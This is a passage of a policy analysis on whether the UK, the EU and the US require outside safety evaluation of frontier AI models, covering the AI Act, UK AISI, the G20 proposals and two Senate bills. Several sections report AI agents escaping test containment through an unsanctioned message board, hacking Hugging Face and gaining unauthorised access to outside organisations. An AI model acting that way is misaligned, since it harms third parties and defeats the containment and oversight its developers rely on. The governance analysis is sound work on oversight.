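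Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute relies on the goodwill of developers and that its access has been under threat. A developer can refuse access, send a model late or restrict what testers may do with it. The developer's government may also discourage cooperation, as the United States did in 2026 when it asked developers not to share models with Britain. Because the institute has to protect these relationships, it could be cautious about publishing embarrassing results. Outsiders would find it difficult to rule this out, even if it has never happened. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

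An incident in July 2026 added to those calls. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about it in September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. The agents did the damage during testing, so giving outsiders a right to examine the finished model just before release would not have prevented it. To prevent a similar incident, an evaluator would have to examine how the developer contains its models during testing.

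The institute is also small compared with the industry it examines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) puts the institute's annual funding at £80 million and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, a ratio of about 0.004%. Much of the £2 trillion pays for buildings and chips, which an evaluator does not need to match, so the ratio overstates the institute's disadvantage. It matters more whether £80 million pays for enough specialists and computing time to examine every important release and later versions of the same models. The last Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, but that money must also fund AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

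### The Data Centre Covenant

On 28 October 2026 HM Treasury set out what it expects of companies that build data centres in *The Data Centre Covenant*, a policy paper that creates no legal duties. The Treasury encourages all data centres to meet five tests, and "strategic" data centres must meet them to qualify for "additional government action".

The tests concern electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. A data centre should pay any energy costs it creates, so that households do not, and make credible commitments for the grid capacity it requests. A strategic site must also agree a Local Benefit Plan, a programme of investment in the surrounding area that grows with the size of the development. This is in addition to the contributions that developers must already make under English planning law.

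Under the environmental test, which is the most technical, new facilities should achieve a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning that cooling and other equipment may use at most 0.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. Sites should also limit their demand for public water and capture waste heat where somebody nearby can use it. Strategic sites should report each year on their energy, water and emissions. On jobs, the Treasury wants paid apprenticeships, a preference for British suppliers and a contribution to British AI hardware. The fifth test is titled "Strengthen Britain's security".

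The value of passing depends on what "additional government action" means, which the Treasury does not define where it introduces the tests. Help with a grid connection could be very valuable to a company facing years of waiting for power, while a letter of support would be worth little. In either case, the government would withhold only extra help, not permission to build, from a company that failed. The Covenant is therefore a weak site condition, much like the Expectations that Australia published in March.

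In its case for the Covenant, the Treasury treats security mainly as a matter of where the computers are. It argues that the health service and defence cannot rely entirely on overseas infrastructure, and that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, partly to have "secure access to AI models locally". The Treasury mentions UK AISI as a national strength but leaves the institute out of its account of how a site qualifies. The tests on energy, communities, the environment and jobs do not depend on which models a site will run. The Covenant has no legal connection to the institute's testing, and even a strict security test could not make evaluation compulsory, because the Covenant is voluntary and no statute gives the institute a right to see a model.

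The government could fairly easily link model testing to its support for data centres, for example by treating a site as strategic only if the frontier developer that rents it has an agreement with UK AISI on testing before release. The agreement would have to bind later tenants too, since a data centre can outlast several generations of models and may change hands. The 6-gigawatt target gives ministers a reason to offer generous help, to which they could attach conditions, but a minister who is short of capacity in 2029 will not want to turn away a large project over a dispute about model testing.

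Parliament is also considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would set binding rules for data centres. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill would extend cyber security rules to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. This would help the government learn of attacks on data centres, but it would not give the institute access to the models inside, which can be dangerous even when the data centre is secure.

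### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into these matters on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why safety concerns had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned UK AISI and senior officials. It published its report on 18 November.

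The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee warns that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company may release a new model without showing it to the institute first, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when the government disagrees with it about a model's safety. The report identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Four bear directly on whether evaluation could become a condition: the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification, safety evidence before release, and a power to halt deployment.

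**Access to models.** A statutory power would let the institute demand a model that a developer preferred not to share. It would be hard to enforce, because firms based in the United States or China develop most of the leading models, and the committee accepts that these firms are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still attach duties to sales in Britain or to a company's British operations. Google DeepMind, for instance, is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American. Such a law would put much less pressure on a developer with no office or paying customers in Britain.

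An evaluator with access to a model may still be unable to check the developer's claims or tell the public what it found. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, but Anthropic can make it withhold certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how the model is built. Anthropic chose to give this access, which is far more than most evaluators get. At a hearing on 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of a safeguard may help people to defeat it. Under a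 voluntary arrangement, though, the company being checked has a large say in what is redacted. A law could give that decision to a regulator, who would see the complete report.

**Evidence before release.** Under a right of access, the institute must ask for the model and find the problems. A duty to produce safety evidence would instead require the developer to explain before release why it believes the model is safe enough. This suits a small institute better, because its staff could concentrate on the weakest parts of the developer's case. But the committee's summary refers to "safety-proof evidence", and proof may be too much to ask. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more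 powerful systems. A law that required strict proof would therefore amount to a ban on the strongest models. Developers could comply much more easily with a duty to disclose their tests, the results and the remaining doubts, and the government would still have evidence to judge.

**Power to stop a release.** The committee points out that UK AISI is not a regulator. If the institute found that a model could help an amateur attack a water company, but the developer thought its safeguards were adequate, the institute could warn the developer and ministers but could not delay the release. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, with the institute providing technical advice. Ministers would need a standard for those decisions, and the committee also lists the missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk as a gap. Agreeing on them will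 be hard. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

These four powers would work best for a model that a company runs on its own computers and sells as a service, because the company can withdraw it. The committee asks for separate measures in two harder cases: stronger safeguards before an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, and controls on training, containment and internal use before release.

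The committee doubts that any single law would be enough. It describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia has agreed to consider. The committee also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. By convention the government replies to a select committee's report within about two months, but it can reject every recommendation.

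### The dispute of early December

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke about AI at the Doha Forum in Qatar. Metreweli had previously run the service's technology, as Constantin (2026) notes in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. According to Lin, Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and to keep a human at the point of decision as systems become more autonomous.

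Metreweli's main argument was that released models "cannot be recalled". This is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If researchers find a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the copies people already have. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off, although neither undoes harm already done.

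A British law would have the least effect where this argument is strongest, because a Chinese developer could publish its weights without selling anything in Britain, and a British user could download them from a foreign website. Britain needs the Chinese government's cooperation to deal with this, as Metreweli said. She thought the two countries could agree on subjects including testing and evaluation, crisis hotlines and incident reporting.

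Business Quarter reports that Metreweli also compared independent evaluation with the safety assessments that aircraft and medicines go through. Both industries show that companies can still develop new products under outside scrutiny. But aviation regulators have decades of accident data and agree on what makes an aircraft safe, while evaluators of frontier models have neither the data nor the agreement. An aircraft's design also stays largely fixed after approval, whereas a developer may change its model every few weeks. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a company should not be the only judge of the safety of a product it profits from.

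In the speech, Metreweli called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "imminent". That would happen inside the company, before any test tied to release, so the warning is a reason to start testing earlier.

The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, responded to the calls for a law in a BBC interview the next day. He said it "would be counterproductive" if Britain took a legal step and lost access to frontier models as a result (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and, after a delay, in China, so Reynolds concluded that no single country could deal with the problem by passing its own law.

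Accounts of the interview differ on what kind of law Reynolds had in mind. Faisal describes a law to slow down frontier AI, while Business Quarter and EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) report that Reynolds rejected compulsory outside testing before release. The objection is much more convincing against a law to slow AI down, because Britain cannot slow development in California and would mostly deprive itself by trying. Compulsory testing would be less demanding. UK AISI's early estimate is that even a thorough round takes only weeks, and some developers already take such tests voluntarily.

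Reynolds's worry still has some basis, since GovAI found that companies have delayed or withheld models in Britain before. Losing access would also do more harm now than it would have a few years ago. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. British defenders without the best models would be at a disadvantage against attackers who had them.

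The size of the risk depends on what the law would require. If it banned every frontier model from sale until the institute had approved it, a developer might well launch in Britain months after everyone else, particularly if the institute was short of staff. If it gave the institute a right to examine models but allowed sales unless a minister intervened, delay alone would give a developer little reason to leave. The developer might still object to the legal liability, or to showing an unreleased model to a foreign government. Australia may soon provide some evidence, because it has a smaller market than Britain and plans to impose an evaluation duty on its own. If the major developers keep selling there, it will be harder to argue that they would abandon Britain over a similar rule.

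EconoTimes adds that Reynolds pointed to Britain's existing system, in which each regulator oversees AI in its own sector. This works reasonably well for particular uses, since a medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator can judge software that approves loans. But a general-purpose model's ability to find flaws in software concerns every sector, and no sector regulator has an obvious duty to test for it. In 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also worried that regulators had too little money compared with the major developers.

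Metreweli's and Reynolds's positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Metreweli addressed the request to developers, and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026) presents the speech as a call for international action, which is also the government's policy. The two differ over what should happen in the meantime if a developer refuses independent evaluation. Metreweli wants evaluation to become an established requirement, while Reynolds's approach lets the developer still sell the model in Britain.

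### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies for 2027. Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he outlined to senior MPs on 30 November. A letter from UK AISI, dated the day before, had warned that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage Burnham read out, in which the institute said it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

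Burnham proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who Burnham suggested might work inside the companies, should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. Finally, AI should serve good purposes, which includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

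The third principle comes closest to a duty of outside evaluation. Experts working inside a company could examine internal models that pre-release tests would miss. They could also grow too close to the company or depend on it for information, so the agreement would need to specify who pays them and whom they report to. For now, Burnham has offered the institute's help to companies that want independent evaluation and its expertise to other countries, both on a voluntary basis.

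The G20 has an advantage over a British statute because the United States and China are both members. If both adopted the same evaluation duty, a developer could not escape it by leaving Britain, and Reynolds's objection would be much weaker. Their membership also makes agreement difficult, because the G20 works by consensus and either country could insist on weaker wording. Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, had become worried about the lack of guardrails. That is encouraging, but a company may want rules for the whole industry and still resist a particular test of its own model.

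The other difficulty is how long this could take. The Prime Minister's Office says that UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Negotiations would follow in 2027, and countries would then have to write any agreement into law. If the institute is right about the pace of development, several generations of models could appear before any duty applied. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks end. Doing so would be easier if officials drafted them now.

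The Commons committee is also looking to the G20 presidency, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention normally binds the states that ratify it, but G20 leaders usually issue declarations without legal force. A Manchester Compact in that form would leave each government to decide whether to make evaluation compulsory. To do so, Britain would still need the statute that Reynolds has rejected.

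## The European Union: evaluation duties for models offered in the single market

Unlike Britain, the EU has a statute, the AI Act, that requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them if they offer them in the Union. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not. Evaluation is therefore a legal condition of market access, but the Act does not create a licence, because a developer may start selling a model without anyone's approval. The Act also does not specify who must do the evaluating, and the clause calling for an independent outsider is in a voluntary code of practice.

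### Models with systemic risk

The Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on one model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

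Under Article 51, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, a model can enter this class in two ways. Benchmarks or other technical tools can show that it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that the Commission set up to advise on these models.

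The threshold is low by current standards. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days, and a cluster ten times as large would need less than three. Later rounds of training add to the total, but computing power used to answer requests does not. If extra computing during answering made a model below the threshold dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on capability tests or designate the model. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

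A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start before training, on the day the developer learns that a model will pass the threshold. According to Recital 112, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers plan large training runs well ahead and reserve the computing power for them. The Commission should therefore hear about a model while there is still time to discuss how the developer will test it.

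These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

### What the developer must do

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

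Article 55 does not require external evaluators. Recital 114, which explains the duty, mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer that used only its own staff could argue that it had complied. The Commission seems to expect more, since its web page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls external evaluators "a key element" in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and cites Article 55 as the basis. Neither the recital nor the web page is binding, and no court has yet ruled on whether purely internal testing of a very capable model is enough.

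In July 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market. That is correct, but it could mislead a casual listener because she did not say who evaluates them. The developer must do so and also decides whether the results are good enough for release, though the Commission can disagree later.

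### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The clearest requirement for outside evaluation is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code to show developers how they could meet the AI Act's general duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign promise to have their models tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by their own staff (quoted in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*).

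A signatory to the Code commits to using an external evaluator unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose safety the signatory has already established, or unless it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

The exception for similarly safe models is sensible for minor updates, since a developer may release several in a year and a full outside evaluation of each would occupy scarce specialists. But the developer makes the comparison, so if its tests miss an ability in the new model, it will wrongly conclude that the two models are equally safe, and an outside evaluator who might have noticed the ability will not examine the model.

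The other exception reflects a real shortage, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model could, for example, help design a pathogen. A reluctant developer could also use it as an excuse, since a company that starts looking late, offers little money or insists on strict secrecy may well find no evaluator. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would then have to judge whether the search was reasonable.

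The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators, which would make such a judgement easier. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. The proposed system would score evaluators on their expertise and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. The proposal is not law, and the AI Office says its views may change. The standard will be difficult to set, because a company could meet a lax one by hiring a friendly consultant, while few evaluators would meet a very strict one and more developers could truthfully say they were unable to find one who did.

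An evaluator that is chosen should have much better access than an ordinary customer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples from the Code, including the model's activations (the values inside the network as it works) and its chains of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers). Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, so that they can test what the model can do, not only whether it refuses. The Code's standard is "adequate" access, but it doesn't define this for each kind of test. Researchers have since proposed a set of Access Levels to make it more specific.

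A company that has not signed must still obey the Act. The European Commission accepts "alternative adequate means" of showing compliance, so a non-signatory could in principle rely on a different form of evaluation, perhaps without an external evaluator. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that its method was as good, without an agreed text to cite. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

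Signing the Code may also help a developer that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Signing does not give the developer immunity, and breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, although a broken commitment to external evaluation would be useful evidence that the developer's risk assessment had been inadequate.

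### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission can have a model evaluated without relying on evaluators the developer chooses. It normally starts with informal technical discussions and, if those are not enough, can demand documents and information under Article 91. The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It may do so to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

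Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, a binding law that took effect in August 2026, sets out how much these evaluators may see. The Commission can ask for the model weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions, work out what worried the Commission, and train the model to do well on them without making it safer.

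When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Banning everyone who has them would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, since they have often learned about them through paid work for developers.

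These rights are stronger than UK AISI's, but the Commission needs staff to use them. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that few of the office's staff work on AI safety. The EU plans to buy more evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, and aims to have it running by 2027. Until then, the Commission will probably be able to examine only a few models in depth.

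The EU thus has three kinds of evaluation, which differ mainly in who chooses the evaluator and who decides what to do about the findings.

| | Developer's own evaluation | External evaluation under the Code | Commission evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Law | Voluntary commitment | Law, used at the Commission's discretion |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Commission |
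| Access | Whatever the developer gives its staff | "Adequate" access, including a version with few safeguards | Up to everything the developer's employees have |
| Who acts on the findings | Developer | Developer | Commission |

### Restrictions and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict or withdraw a model does not require such an evaluation and need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore ask a developer to take a model off the market for refusing an evaluation, which would in effect make evaluation a condition for staying on the market. The Commission would have to defend such a request as proportionate.

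Although the law calls these measures requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's other rules, giving misleading information, or refusing access for an evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

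In urgent cases the Commission can order an interim measure, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power comes from the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to fill in the Act's procedures. Articles 92 and 93 of the Act mention only requests, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislators had not granted. Such an order also could not recall a model whose weights the developer had already published.

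### One model from training to restriction

Suppose a Californian developer decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, and to sell it in Europe. Training is due to start in March and will take about a month on the developer's 100,000 chips of the speed assumed above. The developer already knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February, before training begins.

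In April the developer runs its own tests. It has signed the Code, and the new model is much more capable than anything it has sold before, so it cannot use the exception for similarly safe models. It therefore hires a private evaluator and provides a version without safeguards. The evaluator reports that this version can break into some well-defended computer networks. The developer adds a filter that blocks such requests, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and explains its reasoning in a report for the AI Office. On 1 June it starts selling the model in all 27 member states, which it can do without waiting for the AI Office to reply.

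In July the Scientific Panel alerts the AI Office that users have found a way around the filter. Because the alert concerns a systemic risk, the office can begin an evaluation without first showing that the developer's documents were inadequate. It consults the member states' board, appoints two experts, and gives the developer two weeks to provide access to the weights and the unfiltered version. In September the experts confirm that an amateur could use the model to attack a hospital's network.

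The Commission can now request a better filter. If the developer promises one during discussions with the AI Office, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. If the developer refuses, the Commission can ask it to restrict the model, perhaps to security companies whose identity it has checked, or to withdraw the model from the EU. If the developer refuses this too, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages before imposing a fine.

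By September the model has been on sale for more than three months, and a contested fine would take much longer. The Commission could have ordered the model off the market in July if it had considered the danger urgent and had initial evidence of an infringement. A licensing system would have avoided this delay, but it would also have delayed every model whose filter worked.

### Enforcement since August 2026

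The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such companies in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn about unannounced models that companies use internally.

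According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission's questions included how much access developers gave external evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. The Commission did not send the questions to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some. A company that cooperates early may therefore face fewer formal demands.

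The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

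On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that they could begin in December or be delayed until January, and that the Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. The report relies on unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

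Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to evaluate a model or request a restriction before it opens proceedings. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and a request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The investigations could therefore continue long after the companies have replaced the models involved.

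### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act altogether. Both incidents happened during tests, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Commission could act. The EU's legislators wanted to avoid regulating laboratories, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros can reasonably expect the law to be clear.

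According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks including those from a model's "development". If the exemption covered everything before release, that word would apply to little except the further development of models already on sale.

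How far the two provisions protect the companies depends on which models they were testing. Both apply only before a model goes on the market, so they offer little protection if the company was running another test on a model already on sale in the EU. If the model was an unreleased prototype, the wording favours the company. The hardest case is a prototype that later became a product. The Commission could say that the developer had to take the escape into account before releasing the model, and could penalise it for failing to do so. But the penalty would be for a poor assessment at release, and the escape itself might still go unpunished.

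The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that breaks into a real company's computers is clearly operating outside the laboratory, but neither developer planned for its model to attack anyone. The Commission would have to stretch the definition to cover an accident.

Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This gives the Commission a modest additional argument that the Act applies to the incident, because OpenAI would find it a little awkward to argue otherwise later. The notification does not settle the legal point, since a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

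The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the duty to evaluate. Developers have to look for dangerous abilities before release, and the best tests give a model real tools and difficult targets. If a model escaped from such a test, a broad exemption would mean that the Act had encouraged the test without requiring the developer to contain it. A narrow exemption, however, would extend the Commission's supervision even to experiments in California on models that nobody in Europe can buy, as long as the developer sells some other model in the EU. The Commission can already ask OpenAI and Anthropic for information because both have models on the EU market. Fining a developer for an experiment would claim much more authority than requesting information, and the Court of Justice would probably have to rule on it.

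### Data centres and gigafactories

The AI Act does not make approval or public funding for a data centre depend on evaluation. Its duties fall on the company that provides the model, not on a firm that only builds or runs the data centre. This also applies to "AI gigafactories", the very large computing centres that the EU wants to fund jointly with private investors so that more training takes place in Europe. A model trained in one of them and sold in the EU would have to meet the usual requirements, but the Act does not add requirements based on where the model was trained or who paid for the chips.

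The Act still affects data centres indirectly. The developer must protect the physical infrastructure that its model runs on, and the Commission asked about this in August. When it evaluates a model, the Commission can also demand access to the infrastructure that hosts it, which may belong to another company and be outside Europe. A developer that rents its computers would need a lease that allows it to comply. At a site like Abilene, OpenAI would have to pass the duty on to Oracle, and Oracle perhaps to Crusoe. A condition in a building permit would pass along the same companies in the opposite direction.

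The EU could attach an evaluation condition to gigafactories without changing the AI Act, by writing it into the funding agreement for each site. The agreement could require the operator to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that accept external evaluation of the models they train there, including models they never sell. This would fill part of the gap that the research exemption leaves. But the main purpose of the gigafactories is to help European developers catch up, and those developers would bear most of the burden. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the summer's incidents, can train in the United States and would not have to accept the condition.

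## The United States: bills that tie construction or release to federal safety review

No US federal statute requires a frontier developer to let an outsider test a model before release. Federal agencies test some models before release, but developers can decline. Two bills before Congress would go further. One would stop data-centre construction until Congress makes federal approval compulsory for AI products. The other would ban the release of very large models unless their developers take part in a federal testing programme. The Senate referred both bills to its Commerce Committee. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

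### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on 24 June, which her office announced in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

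From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an "artificial intelligence data center", or upgrade one. A site counts, whatever its size, if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. A bank's large modern data centre could therefore fall under the ban without running any AI. Existing data centres could keep operating, but the bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether a company could replace its old chips with faster ones, which might add as much computing power as a new building.

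The halt would last until Congress had passed laws on three subjects and expressly ended it. On model safety, the laws would have to require the federal government to "review and approve artificial intelligence products before those products are released", to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains from AI. Finally, they would have to prevent later data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and allow affected communities to reject them.

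The bill therefore includes review before release, in a stricter form than in the EU, where a developer can start selling without anyone's approval. But the bill only outlines a law that Congress would still have to write. It does not name a reviewing agency, define an "artificial intelligence product" or give outside assessors a role. "Safe and effective" is the American legal standard for medicines, and evaluators have no method for testing models as well established as a clinical trial.

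The condition is unusual because Congress has to meet it, so a developer that opened every model to independent evaluators would still be unable to build. Its likely effect is to give companies that want to build a reason to lobby for a safety law. That lobbying could fail, because Congress might agree on model review but not on how to share the wealth of AI companies, or might repeal the moratorium without passing a safety law.

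In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office calls the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would pause construction, but developers could still train models in their existing data centres and use those models internally. The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site under eleven headings, including water use, noise and wages, but none of the headings covers the models trained or run there.

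### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill does not address construction. FedScoop noted that President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety at the time.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. Unlike the European Commission, the Secretary could not simply designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

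Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. The department already runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it has secure computers and staff with security clearances. The program's testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use. They would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a broad term that includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the model's operators, and significant damage to the labour market. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

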